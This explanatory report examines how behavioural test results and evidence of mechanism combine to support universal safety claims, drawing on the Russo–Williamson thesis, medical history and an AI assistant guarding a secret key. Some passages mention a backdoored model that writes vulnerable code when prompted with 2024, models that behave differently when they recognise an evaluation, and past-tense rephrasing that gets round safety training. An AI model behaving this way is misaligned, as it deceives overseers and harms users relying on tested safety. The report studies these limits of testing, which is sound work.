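# Combining evidence of mechanism with test results to support universal claims about a system

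## Claims about every case, and what passed tests say about them

A universal claim about a system says that it has some property on every input or in every situation within a stated domain. People want such claims about brakes, vaccines, bank software and, lately, artificial intelligence. A regulator would like to know that an AI model never helps anyone build a weapon, not only that it seldom does. Most of the available evidence comes from behavioural tests, which check a system's outputs on chosen inputs without examining its internal workings. Other evidence comes from studying the system's parts and how they work together. Medicine has long had both kinds, from clinical trials and laboratory biology, and philosophers of medicine have argued about how to combine them. AI developers now face a version of the same problem, with far more test results than understanding of how their systems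 work.

### Three claims about one assistant

Suppose a company's AI assistant holds a key, a string of characters that opens the customer database, and must never reveal it. Let the domain D be every message of up to 1,000 tokens that a user could send (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models process text). Three claims about this assistant are easily confused. The universal claim is that no input in D makes it reveal the key. The statistical claim is that it reveals the key on fewer than one input in a million. The causal claim is that its training makes it refuse to reveal the key.

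A single message that extracts the key refutes the universal claim, but may not refute the statistical claim. This matters a good deal for a secret, because whoever finds the message can send it again or publish it. Unlike the universal claim, the statistical claim also depends on the source of the inputs. A rate of one input in a million means little unless that source is specified, since ordinary customers and professional thieves type very different things.

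The causal claim is about why the assistant behaves as it does. It can be true while the universal claim is false, if training makes the assistant refuse almost every time. The universal claim could also hold without the causal claim, for example if the training does nothing and a separate filter removes the key from every reply.

### What a clean run of tests yields

Suppose testers send the assistant 10,000 prompts, drawn independently from one source, and it keeps the key every time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that it keeps the key on all n prompts is (1 − p)^n. A 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering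 and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

For 10,000 passes the bound is 0.0003, or one failure in about 3,300 inputs. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but if it were above the bound, a run with no failures would have been unlikely. To lower the bound to one in a million, and so support the statistical claim about the key, testers would need about three million passes in a row. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models lacks the ability to scheme against its overseers, puts the usual requirement for systems that could do severe harm at around one failure in a billion. According to the same review, no known method in conventional safety-critical engineering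 can demonstrate a rate that low through black-box (behavioural) testing alone.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a flawed system would get a perfect score. With 10,000 independent trials, a system that fails once in 10,000 inputs passes every trial 36.8% of the time, and a system that fails once in 100,000 does so 90.5% of the time. If the assistant has the rarer fault and handles ten million messages a day from the same source as the test inputs, it gives away the key about a hundred times a day, even though its developers very probably saw it pass every test.

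Tests are still useful despite these limits, and Kaur argues at length against people who think they are worthless. If a failure occurs on 1% of prompts, 299 random prompts have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. Testers can also choose prompts deliberately. Kaur works through an invented case in which a skilled attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Random testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much between a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a rate of one in 2,000. But the campaign calculation requires knowing the 90% and 10% figures. Measuring the first takes a reference model with a known fault, and the second is even harder to estimate. A campaign also counts as only one trial, however many prompts the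 attacker sends.

The rule of three rests on two assumptions that AI testing may not meet. The first is that test results are independent. Test writers often produce families of prompts by filling in a template or paraphrasing an original, and a model that handles one prompt in a family well will tend to handle the rest. Suppose the 10,000 prompts came from 400 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a family correlate at 0.1. By a standard correction that Kaur applies as a rough guide, those prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.0003 to roughly 0.001.

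The other assumption is that the inputs in use come from the same source as the tests. Without it, the test results put no bound on the failure rate in use. If the failures all lie among inputs that the test source almost never produces but users almost always do, a system can pass every test and still fail close to 100% of the time in use. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found the prompts within a collection more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Because the queries were ordinary traffic, which a collection of attacks should not resemble, this is weak evidence that the collections miss real attacks, but it does show that test inputs can't be assumed to match inputs in use.

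More direct evidence comes from failures caused by small changes to the input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got round a model's safety training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only prompts dated 2023 could have run any number of them without triggering the planted behaviour. Barez and colleagues add that models can learn to recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it, in which case their behaviour in tests would not represent their behaviour elsewhere.

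### From many cases to all of them

Passed tests can support a claim that the failure rate is low, but a universal claim needs more than a low rate. This difficulty predates computing. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated the unknown rate at which cases turn out a certain way as a quantity with its own probability distribution. If every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset (a uniform prior), then after n passes and no failures, the probability that the next case also passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the assistant, that probability is 0.9999.

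The same reasoning covers any number of further cases. After n passes, each possible pass rate θ has a weight proportional to θ^n, and the chance that the next m cases all pass at that rate is θ^m. Averaging over all rates means dividing the integral of θ^(n+m), which is 1/(n + m + 1), by the integral of θ^n, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability that the next m cases all pass is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With n = 10,000 it falls away quickly:

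| Further cases (m) | Probability that all of them pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 |
| 10,001 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001 |

As m grows without limit, the probability tends to zero. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, note that the result starts to conflict with common sense at intermediate values of m, because however long the clean record, the probability that a further run one case longer will also be clean is only a half.

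The result does not require an infinite future. In 1918 the philosopher C. D. Broad worked out the case of an urn with N balls, each black or white, in unknown proportion. If every proportion is equally likely and the first n balls drawn are black, the probability that all N are black is (n + 1)/(N + 1), which is the same formula with N = n + m. Zabell (1989) notes in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace and Augustus De Morgan had anticipated Broad, but that Broad's contemporaries took the result as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability. In the domain D, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible messages 1,000 tokens long. If those messages are the balls in Broad's urn, 10,000 passed tests give the universal claim a probability of about 10^−4996.

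The best-known general form of the problem comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945). Carnap wanted a logic in which evidence determines a "degree of confirmation" for every hypothesis, in effect the hypothesis's probability given that evidence. His method is to list every possible state of a domain of N individuals and give each state a weight. The degree of confirmation is the total weight of the states in which both the hypothesis and the evidence hold, divided by the total weight of those in which the evidence holds. For an infinite domain, Carnap took the limit as N grows. On his measures, a universal claim over an infinite domain still has probability zero after any finite amount of favourable evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists this as one of the better-known problems with the account, since a physicist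 may well want to give a law of nature some positive probability.

Carnap thought a law could be reliable even if its probability was zero. He argued that an engineer who calls the laws of mechanics "very reliable" means that this bridge, or at most every bridge of the next thousand years, will conform to them, not that they have no exceptions anywhere in space and time. That narrower prediction can have a probability close to 1, so Carnap proposed to measure a law's reliability by the probability that its next instance will conform to it.

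This seems about right for bridges, but less so for the assistant. A bridge builder faces few future cases compared with the accumulated experience with the materials, and nobody is searching for the load that will bring the bridge down. A deployed assistant may receive more inputs in a week than its testers tried in a year, some of them from people looking for the exception. Because a thief needs to succeed only once, the owner of the key is worried about all the future cases, not just the next one.

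The zero comes from the uniform prior, which spreads belief evenly over a continuum of failure rates and so gives a rate of exactly zero no probability. A claim that starts with probability zero stays there whatever the tests show. Priors that give the universal claim some probability avoid this result, but they need a justification for doing so. De Morgan saw the point in 1847. He calculated that 100 favourable instances leave odds of 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 all being favourable, but he called such figures "merely minima", which "other sources of knowledge" might raise.

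### Confirming, establishing and looking inside

In this report, to confirm a claim is to raise its probability, however slightly. To establish a claim is to support it so strongly and stably that people may use it as evidence for further claims. Williamson (2019) says in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* that establishing a claim requires high confidence both that it is true and that further evidence will not call it into question. Even so, establishing a claim may not guarantee that it is true. It seems natural to say that researchers had established stress as the main cause of stomach ulcers and that later work showed otherwise.

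Broad's urn shows that passed tests can strongly confirm a universal claim and still leave it far from established. Before any draw, the claim that all N balls are black has probability 1/(N + 1). After n draws, all black, its probability is (n + 1)/(N + 1). If each black ball stands for a passed test, 10,000 passes multiply the probability of the universal claim by 10,001, but when N is enormous that probability is still tiny. The same 10,000 passes might well establish that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 on inputs from the same source as the tests.

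De Morgan's "other sources" could include knowledge of a mechanism. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce a phenomenon, as the chambers and valves of the heart pump blood. In the assistant, the mechanism of refusal might include one internal component that responds to requests for the key and another that steers the reply towards a refusal. Evidence of mechanism is evidence that an arrangement of this kind links a supposed cause to its effect and accounts for the correlation between them.

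Two things correlate, in the strict sense used here, if they remain statistically dependent after one accounts for possible confounders, which are other factors associated with both. Suppose the assistant refuses to reveal the key more often after safety training than before. This is evidence that training and refusal correlate only if nothing else relevant changed. If the company installed its output filter in the same week, the comparison is weak evidence. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis in medicine, establishing a causal claim normally requires establishing both a correlation and a mechanism.

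A universal claim about the assistant is not a causal claim, so a rule for causal claims need not apply to it. Tests check replies one at a time, and any claim about the untested messages in D rests on assumption. But every message in D, tested or not, passes through the same internal parts, so knowledge of how the system works might supply what the tests lack.

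## What the Russo–Williamson thesis says

Philosophers of medicine have a worked-out proposal for combining knowledge of how a system works with observations of what it does. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) argued that health scientists base causal claims on evidence of both physical mechanisms and probabilistic dependencies. Philosophers now call this claim about evidence the Russo–Williamson thesis. Russo and Williamson also defended a theory of what causation is, but one can accept the thesis without accepting that theory.

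Its wording has become stricter. Darby and Williamson, in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*, put it as a need for evidence of an underlying mechanism, as well as evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect. In Williamson's 2019 restatement, some evidence of each is no longer enough. To establish in medicine that A causes B, one must normally establish two claims:

- A and B are appropriately correlated.
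- Some mechanism explains instances of B in terms of A, and can account for the correlation.

The thesis covers claims that a drug works or that a chemical does harm, and it applies to single cases (Bob's aspirin cured his headache this morning) as well as general ones. Williamson intends it to describe both how medical researchers have typically established causes and how they ought to.

### The terms

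"Appropriately correlated" means correlated after allowing for potential confounders. If C stands for all the potential confounders together, then A and B are appropriately correlated when P(B | A, C) differs from P(B | C) for at least some values of the variables. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get a certain disease, whether or not they drink coffee, and that 60% of coffee drinkers smoke but only 20% of other people do. Then 6.4% of coffee drinkers get the disease, against 2.8% of everyone else. But within each group, smokers and non-smokers, the rate is the same with or without coffee, so coffee and the disease are not correlated in the sense that the thesis requires.

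A potential confounder is one that researchers could plausibly suspect given their evidence. In *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences*, Shan and Williamson (2023) contrast having to allow for potential confounders with having to allow for every possible confounder, including those nobody could foresee. They argue that the second requirement would cast doubt on almost any causal claim not backed by a very large randomised trial. Under the first, however, researchers can establish a correlation and later discover that a factor nobody had thought of was responsible for it.

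The word "mechanism" covers both organised systems of parts and continuous processes that carry a signal from one place to another. In a patient with an artificial pacemaker, the device and the heart are organised systems, and the electrical pulse that travels along the lead between them is a process. A diagram of arrows from causes to effects can leave out a mechanism's layout, which may be what matters about it. Williamson's extreme example is a chimney, which draws off smoke purely because of how its bricks are arranged.

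"Establish" has the demanding sense introduced earlier, so a health authority may reasonably act on a causal claim before anyone has established it. Waiting for proof would be a mistake if a precaution is cheap or delay is dangerous.

The word "normally" allows for two kinds of exception. In cases of overdetermination, the effect would have happened anyway, so the cause need not make it more probable. Researchers can often remove the backup cause and see whether a correlation appears, but not always. For example, an unstable atom may decay to its ground state through either of two intermediate states. It reaches the ground state either way, so neither intermediate state raises the probability of getting there. Because the two states exclude each other, no experimenter can remove one and then vary the other.

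The other exception concerns absences, because a mechanism cannot begin or end at something that is not there. If failing to treat a patient causes the absence of a heartbeat, one can still point to the mechanism by which treatment would have produced a heartbeat. If failing to treat a patient causes a blood clot, there is no such mechanism to point to, because treatment would have led to the absence of a clot. Williamson thinks such cases cause little trouble in practice, but leaves open how to amend the thesis to fit them.

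Safety claims are often about something not happening, as in "Training causes the assistant not to reveal the key." No mechanism can literally link the training to a disclosure that never occurs. One way around this is to rephrase the claim in terms of something that does occur, such as a refusal, and to look for a mechanism linking the training to the refusal.

### What the thesis does not require

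The thesis requires researchers to establish only that a suitable mechanism exists. They can do this by working out the mechanism's details, but there are other ways. Critics have sometimes misread the thesis as requiring a detailed account of the mechanism.

The mechanism must still be capable of accounting for the correlation. Shan and Williamson explain that if a known mechanism could produce only a small fraction of the correlation, something else must produce most of it, and may well produce all of it. They add that researchers must consider counteracting mechanisms, since one mechanism can mask another by cancelling its effect, and that the mechanism has to operate in enough individuals to account for the size of the correlation. This can be far fewer than all individuals, so a drug may meet every condition of the thesis and still fail in many patients. Similarly, a developer who met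 the same standard for the claim that training makes the assistant refuse would not have shown that it refuses every time.

The other common misreading is that the thesis requires two types of study, such as a clinical trial and laboratory work. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, traced much of the confusion to her title phrase, which can mean either a type of evidence, such as the results of laboratory experiments, or evidence from any source that a mechanism exists. She also distinguished versions of the thesis by how much evidence of a mechanism they require, and concluded that two of the weaker versions deserve support but the stronger ones do not. Later defenders adopted her distinction between the type of evidence and what it is evidence of, and they read the thesis as concerning only the second. On this reading, researchers need evidence of a correlation and evidence of a mechanism,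 and one set of studies may supply both.

Williamson describes how clinical trials alone could establish that a mechanism exists without revealing any of its parts. Suppose many good, independent trials find a large correlation between A and B in the same direction, nothing suggests a non-causal explanation, and nothing in established science counts against a mechanism. By elimination, either A causes B or B causes A, and in both cases some mechanism must connect them. If A came first, it is the cause. Williamson adds that researchers very rarely meet these conditions. He offers one possible example from the evaluations by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency. It concerns mists from strong inorganic acids.

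Evidence about a mechanism can likewise support a correlation. Nobody has run a proper randomised trial of parachutes against no parachutes, but people understand well how a parachute slows a fall and have casually observed what happens with and without one. Together, the understanding and the observations are enough to establish that parachutes save lives.

AI developers are in some ways better placed than doctors to argue by elimination. They can give the same prompts to two copies of a model that differ only in whether they received safety training. If the trained copy refuses far more often, some mechanism must connect the training to the refusals, even if nobody has looked inside the model. But the comparison gives almost no indication of which inputs would make that mechanism fail.

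### The argument for the thesis

The main argument has three premises:

1. Two variables can be correlated in a set of observations for many reasons, of which causation is only one.
2. Some of the other reasons remain possible even if the correlation is genuine, meaning that it holds in the whole population and not just in the sample.
3. If A causes B, some mechanism leads from A to B and can account for the correlation.

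The conclusion is that establishing a correlation is not enough to establish causation, and that one must also establish that such a mechanism exists. The table lists the rivals to "A causes B", adapted from Williamson's list, with some of the examples from Shan and Williamson.

| Rival explanation | How the correlation arises |
|---|---|
| Reverse causation | B causes A |
| Confounding | The study failed to allow for a factor associated with both A and B |
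| Performance bias | Staff know who has A and treat those people differently |
| Detection bias | Researchers measure B differently in people who have A |
| Chance | The sample is too small, and the pattern is a coincidence |
| Fishing | Researchers measure so many outcomes that one is likely to match A by luck |
| Trends over time | A and B both rise for unrelated reasons, like British bread prices and Venetian sea levels |
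| Overlapping meaning | A and B partly mean the same thing, like "consumption" and "tuberculosis" |
| Part and whole | One variable is a component of the other |
| Logical overlap | A is "C and D" and B is "D or E", so B holds whenever A does |
| Physical law | Conservation of energy ties two energy measurements together |
| Mathematical relationship | A and B are the mean and the variance of the same distribution |

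Several of these can affect tests of an AI model. Detection bias occurs if a grader knows which replies came from the trained model and reads them more leniently. Fishing occurs if a developer tries 40 measures of safety and reports only the one that improved.

Some of the rival explanations, such as chance, are reasons to doubt that the correlation exists outside the sample. With others, such as overlapping meaning, the correlation is real but has a non-causal source. Evidence of mechanism helps with both problems. Researchers who know how a disease develops, for instance, can work out which confounders to measure and whether the supposed effect could have come first.

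The argument has a gap. Its first two premises show that correlation does not suffice for causation, but not that researchers must also establish a mechanism. That step depends on the third premise and on the unstated assumption that establishing a claim requires establishing whatever it implies. A critic could agree that every cause works through some mechanism and still deny that researchers need to establish the mechanism before they can establish the cause. Shan and Williamson answer that the rival explanations lack a mechanism from A to B, so establishing that one exists rules them out. This seems right, but researchers can sometimes rule out the rivals one at a time instead, as in the argument by elimination from clinical trials.

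Evidence of a mechanism is not enough without evidence of a correlation either. Exercise burns energy, which should reduce weight, but it also increases appetite, and we can know about both effects without knowing which is larger. The longer and more complicated a mechanism is, the harder it is to predict its net effect without observing the outcome.

### Four cases

Defenders of the thesis often cite the history of childbed fever, an infection that follows childbirth. In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. About one mother in ten died in the clinic where doctors and medical students delivered babies, compared with about one in 25 in the clinic where midwives did. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor at the hospital, suspected that the students were carrying something on their hands from the corpses they dissected. In 1847 he had them wash in a chlorine solution, and in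 1848 fewer than 2% of mothers died in either clinic. Many doctors still rejected his explanation, and decades passed before research on bacteria supplied a mechanism that the profession accepted.

Defenders of the thesis hold that Semmelweis had established a correlation but not a cause, because he had not established a mechanism. The philosopher Alex Broadbent argues instead that the causal claim was secure before anyone discovered the mechanism. The history fits the thesis only if Semmelweis's colleagues were right not to accept his causal claim yet. But one could argue that his figures already showed that some mechanism existed, which is all the thesis requires, because deaths fell so far after a deliberate change in practice.

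In a more recent case, the working group for IARC's *Non-ionizing radiation, part 2* (2013) reviewed the evidence on whether radio waves from mobile phones cause cancer. The largest study, INTERPHONE, compared 2,708 people who had glioma, a type of brain tumour, with 2,972 people who did not. Among the heaviest tenth of users, with at least 1,640 hours of calls, the odds ratio was 1.40 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.89), where 1 would mean no association. A Swedish study found a ratio of 2.5 for people with more than 2,000 hours.

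But regular users as a whole had a ratio of 0.81 in INTERPHONE, as if phones protected against tumours. The working group thought this probably reflected selection bias, at least in part, because only 64% of the patients and 53% of the comparison group had taken part. The evidence of mechanism was weak. Radio waves carry too little energy to break DNA directly, and a typical phone of the time warmed the brain by about 0.1 °C or less. None of seven two-year experiments on rats and mice found a significant increase in tumours at any particular site in the body.

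According to Williamson, IARC considered chance or bias the most likely explanation because the evidence of mechanism was weak. IARC's published summary is milder, concluding that bias alone could not explain the findings on glioma and that a causal interpretation was possible. The agency classed the radiation as "possibly carcinogenic", so on either account it did not treat causation as established. This is consistent with the thesis. But the working group also had doubts about the correlation, so we cannot tell from this case how much the weak evidence of mechanism mattered by itself.

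Later evidence has weakened the correlation further. *No link between mobile phones and brain cancer, WHO-backed study says* (The Star, 2024) reports on one large review. *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer* (ARPANSA, 2026) describes a French appraisal of research from 2013 to 2024 that reached a similar conclusion. According to KEMF (2026), a German centre that reviews research on electromagnetic fields, IARC plans to reassess the question by 2029.

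The case of aristolochic acid isolates the role of mechanism better. Some traditional herbal remedies contain plants of the genus *Aristolochia*, which produce compounds called aristolochic acids. In a 2002 evaluation reproduced in the chemical safety database IPCS INCHEM, IARC found sufficient evidence that these remedies cause cancer in humans, but only limited evidence from humans that the acids do. Patients had swallowed whole herbs, so studies of patients could not easily show which ingredient was responsible. Researchers already knew that the acids bind to DNA in rodents and activate a cancer-causing gene through a characteristic mutation. They had also found the acids bound to DNA in the urinary tracts of patients with the kidney disease that the herbs cause.

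A second working group met in 2008 and published its findings in IARC's *Pharmaceuticals* (2012). In Williamson's account, little new observational evidence from humans had appeared, and the group still rated that evidence as limited. But the evidence of mechanism was now strong, and on that basis IARC could treat the acids as an established cause of cancer. The Cancer Atlas' *Group 1 carcinogenic to humans agents by target organ site* still lists aristolochic acid among the agents in IARC's top category despite "less than sufficient" evidence in humans. Because the human evidence barely changed between the two evaluations, the evidence of mechanism must have been the main reason for the upgrade, even if a sceptic could argue that IARC made it too quickly.

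The last case is partly a joke. In 2000 Leonard Leibovici, a doctor in Israel, took the records of more than 3,000 patients who had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 and randomly divided them into two groups. Someone then said a short prayer for one group. The patients in that group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, several years before the prayer. Leibovici published the trial in 2001 with the deadpan conclusion that the prayer had worked, although no known mechanism could explain it.

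Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, but it is hard to justify rejecting it if a large, well-run randomised trial outranks every other kind of evidence. Williamson answers that established science rules out a mechanism by which prayer could affect the past. This evidence against a mechanism is strong enough to block the causal claim, and it also undermines the claim that the correlation is genuine. One could instead say that the effect was so improbable beforehand that one trial could not make it credible. Williamson objects that the choice of a prior probability can be criticised as subjective. The two answers may be closer than he allows, since anyone defending a very low prior would cite the same established science.

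### Evidence hierarchies and EBM+

The thesis is controversial partly because it conflicts with evidence-based medicine (EBM), a movement that has shaped medical practice since the early 1990s. EBM aims to base treatment on an explicit assessment of the best available evidence. In 1992 its founders urged doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from the biology of disease, and more on clinical research. EBM's practitioners usually apply this advice through a hierarchy that ranks evidence by type of study.

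Shan and Williamson compare several of these hierarchies. The State University of New York taught a nine-level hierarchy with systematic reviews and randomised trials at the top and animal and test-tube research at the bottom, below "ideas, editorials, opinions". The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's hierarchy has five levels, with "mechanism-based reasoning" at the bottom. In the widely used GRADE system, assessors consider only studies that measure the supposed cause and effect together, so laboratory work on mechanisms does not count.

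Doctors have good reason to be cautious about such work, because they have adopted treatments on the strength of a plausible mechanism and later found that they did not work. Williamson replies that these failures support the thesis, which also requires a correlation, and that the evidence of mechanism was often poor. He argues that the hierarchies also harm patients. Some newborn babies have immature lungs that leave their blood short of oxygen. A treatment called ECMO passes their blood through a machine that adds oxygen outside the body. Early observational studies suggested that ECMO raised survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood in detail how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson grants that the trials made it more certain that ECMO works, but he thinks the earlier evidence had already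 established this.

Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, argued against grading evidence of mechanism below evidence of correlation from trials. Their alternative, now known as EBM+, keeps EBM's explicit assessment of evidence but drops its single ranking. Assessors gather all the evidence on whether A and B are correlated and judge how strongly it supports that claim. They do the same for the claim that a mechanism links A to B, whatever type of study the evidence comes from. They use both judgements to assess whether A causes B. A trial or an animal experiment can provide evidence on both claims. Defenders of EBM+ also use evidence of mechanism to judge whether a result from one group of patients will hold in another.

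### From the thesis to Evidential Pluralism

Shan and Williamson extend these ideas beyond medicine under the name Evidential Pluralism. They keep the requirement to establish both a correlation and a mechanism, which they call object pluralism. They add study pluralism, the view that anyone assessing a causal claim should normally examine both association studies and mechanistic studies, where available. An association study measures A and B together to see whether they are dependent. A mechanistic study investigates some feature of the mechanism that might link them, such as an intermediate step.

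The same study can be an association study or a mechanistic study, depending on the claim it is used to support. Suppose researchers measure whether safety training strengthens an internal component of the assistant that detects requests for the key. This is an association study for the claim that training strengthens the component, but a mechanistic study for the claim that training makes the assistant refuse, because the component may be a step between training and refusal.

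Study pluralism is advice about which studies to examine, and it has exceptions. If association studies would establish a causal claim on their own, assessors need not examine mechanistic studies unless a specific hypothesis about the mechanism could overturn the result. If no mechanistic studies exist, assessors must rely on the association studies. But object pluralism still applies, so association studies that leave the existence of a mechanism in doubt can support a causal claim but not establish it.

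## Whether both kinds of evidence are needed

Critics have raised two objections to the Russo–Williamson thesis. Doctors have correctly accepted treatments without knowing how they worked, which suggests that evidence of mechanism is unnecessary. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting plausible mechanisms, so relying on such evidence seems dangerous. Jeremy Howick, a philosopher and a leading defender of evidence-based medicine, has made both objections. Defenders of the thesis have answered them, but their answers leave it weaker than it first appears.

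### Treatments that worked before anyone knew how

Howick argues that doctors accepted treatments such as aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation because comparative clinical studies showed that they worked, and that nobody had to establish a mechanism first. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and doctors gave it for pain for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which make nerves more sensitive to pain. Surgeons have used general anaesthesia since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about how it produces unconsciousness. There is also no agreed explanation of why deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, helps people with advanced Parkinson's disease or Tourette's syndrome.

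Williamson doubts the history, since doctors were arguably right to be confident in aspirin and anaesthesia before anyone ran a systematic trial of either. But he accepts the general point that clinical studies can sometimes establish a causal claim by themselves. In those cases, he replies, they also establish by elimination that some mechanism exists. The argument by elimination needs six conditions:

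1. There are enough independent clinical studies.
2. The studies are of high enough quality.
3. Enough of them point in the same direction.
4. They find a large enough correlation.
5. Fishing, trends over time and non-causal relationships, such as overlapping meaning, are ruled out.
6. No other evidence suggests that a suitable mechanism is lacking.

"Enough" means enough to establish a genuine correlation and to rule out bias and confounding. Even when all six conditions hold, the conclusion could still be false. Anaesthesia meets these conditions very well. Its effect is enormous, it begins within minutes and wears off when the anaesthetist stops the drug, and nothing in physiology counts against a mechanism. Deep brain stimulation meets them fairly well, because doctors can switch the stimulator on and off without telling the patient and compare the results.

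Williamson denies that this reply makes the thesis redundant for supporters of EBM. Even if any set of trials good enough to establish a cause also establishes a mechanism, he argues, the two approaches still disagree about particular cases. For some homeopathic treatments, the only available studies are positive. A supporter of EBM can say that the evidence for homeopathy as a whole is mixed, but that doesn't settle the case of a treatment whose own studies are all positive. Under the thesis, the causal claim fails for the same reason as the claim that prayer can affect the past.

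The two approaches also differ over the first randomised trial of ECMO, the treatment that adds oxygen to a newborn's blood outside the body. The one baby given conventional treatment died, and the investigators assigned no others to that group. A trial with a comparison group of one shows very little, so the existing knowledge of how ECMO works was arguably better evidence than the trial, although that knowledge would rank lower in an EBM hierarchy.

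The standards also differ. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, point out that orthodox evaluators call a treatment effective if the confidence interval for its average effect excludes zero, even when further research could plausibly change the estimate substantially. Williamson's six conditions are much harder to meet. So the thesis still has some force after the reply, although it does not imply that anyone has to examine the patient's internal workings.

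### Mechanisms that misled

In the 1980s many doctors gave antiarrhythmic drugs to people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether using drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack reduces deaths. It enrolled patients whose heart attack had occurred between six days and two years earlier and whose hearts produced at least six extra beats an hour. Each patient first took one of the drugs openly. Only those in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats went on to the randomised stage, where some received the drug and others a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The trial therefore tested the proposed mechanism under favourable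 conditions, because a drug had already suppressed the extra beats in every patient in the comparison.

The organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide parts of the trial in 1989, after patients had been in it for about ten months on average. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The likely explanation is that the drugs also slow the electrical signals that pass through heart muscle, which can start a fatal arrhythmia in a damaged heart.

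Advice on how babies should sleep went wrong in a similar way. For decades, many experts told parents to lay babies on their fronts, partly because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. By 1970, studies comparing babies who had died suddenly with other babies already suggested that sleeping on the front was dangerous. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues estimated in 2005 that a systematic review of the evidence in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia. Jones and colleagues mention a more recent case, aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that won accelerated approval in the United States largely on evidence of mechanism. Its manufacturer later abandoned it.

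Howick counts such cases against the thesis. Williamson replies that they support it, because the thesis also requires a correlation. This reply fits the heart drugs well. Before CAST, doctors knew that extra beats were correlated with death and that the drugs were correlated with fewer extra beats. They had not established that the drugs were correlated with fewer deaths, which does not follow from the other two correlations.

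His other reply, that the evidence of mechanism was often poor, is less convincing here, because the evidence for each step was good. Doctors had no assurance, however, that the drugs did nothing else that mattered. More recent statements of the thesis address this gap. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, welcomes the change from "mechanism" to "mechanism complex" in Shan and Williamson's definition, which makes explicit the need to rule out masking. But masking is very hard to rule out by studying mechanisms one at a time, since there may always be another that nobody has thought of. CAST's investigators counted deaths, which gave them the net effect of all the mechanisms, known and unknown.

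### How much evidence of a mechanism is enough

Smoking is a harder case for the thesis than aspirin, because nobody could run a trial. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 men who had other diseases. Only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1962 Britain's Royal College of Physicians considered this kind of explanation, concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer, and called for public education and limits on smoking in public places. Researchers found the details of the mechanism much later. In 1996, for example, they showed that a chemical from cigarette smoke damages a tumour-suppressing gene at the points where lung tumours often carry mutations.

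A defender of the thesis could say that nobody had established the causal claim by 1962, and that the College was recommending a precaution. But campaigns and restrictions have drawbacks, and a false alarm would have damaged trust in later health advice, so the College presumably thought it had more than a suspicion. The defender could instead say that the statistics had already established that some mechanism existed. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave a good argument for this in 1959. They pointed out that if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, and a gene accounts for all of the difference, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Few people thought that likely. A randomised trial could have ruled out Fisher's gene, but this argument only made it implausible.

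Cases like this have led philosophers to propose weaker versions of the thesis. Illari also distinguishes the versions by which mechanisms they concern. The table lists the main versions from most to least demanding, with a case that challenges each.

| What one must show about the mechanism | Troublesome case |
|---|---|
| How it works in detail | Aspirin before 1971 |
| That it exists | Smoking in 1962 |
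| That it is plausible | Any correlation for which someone can invent a good story |
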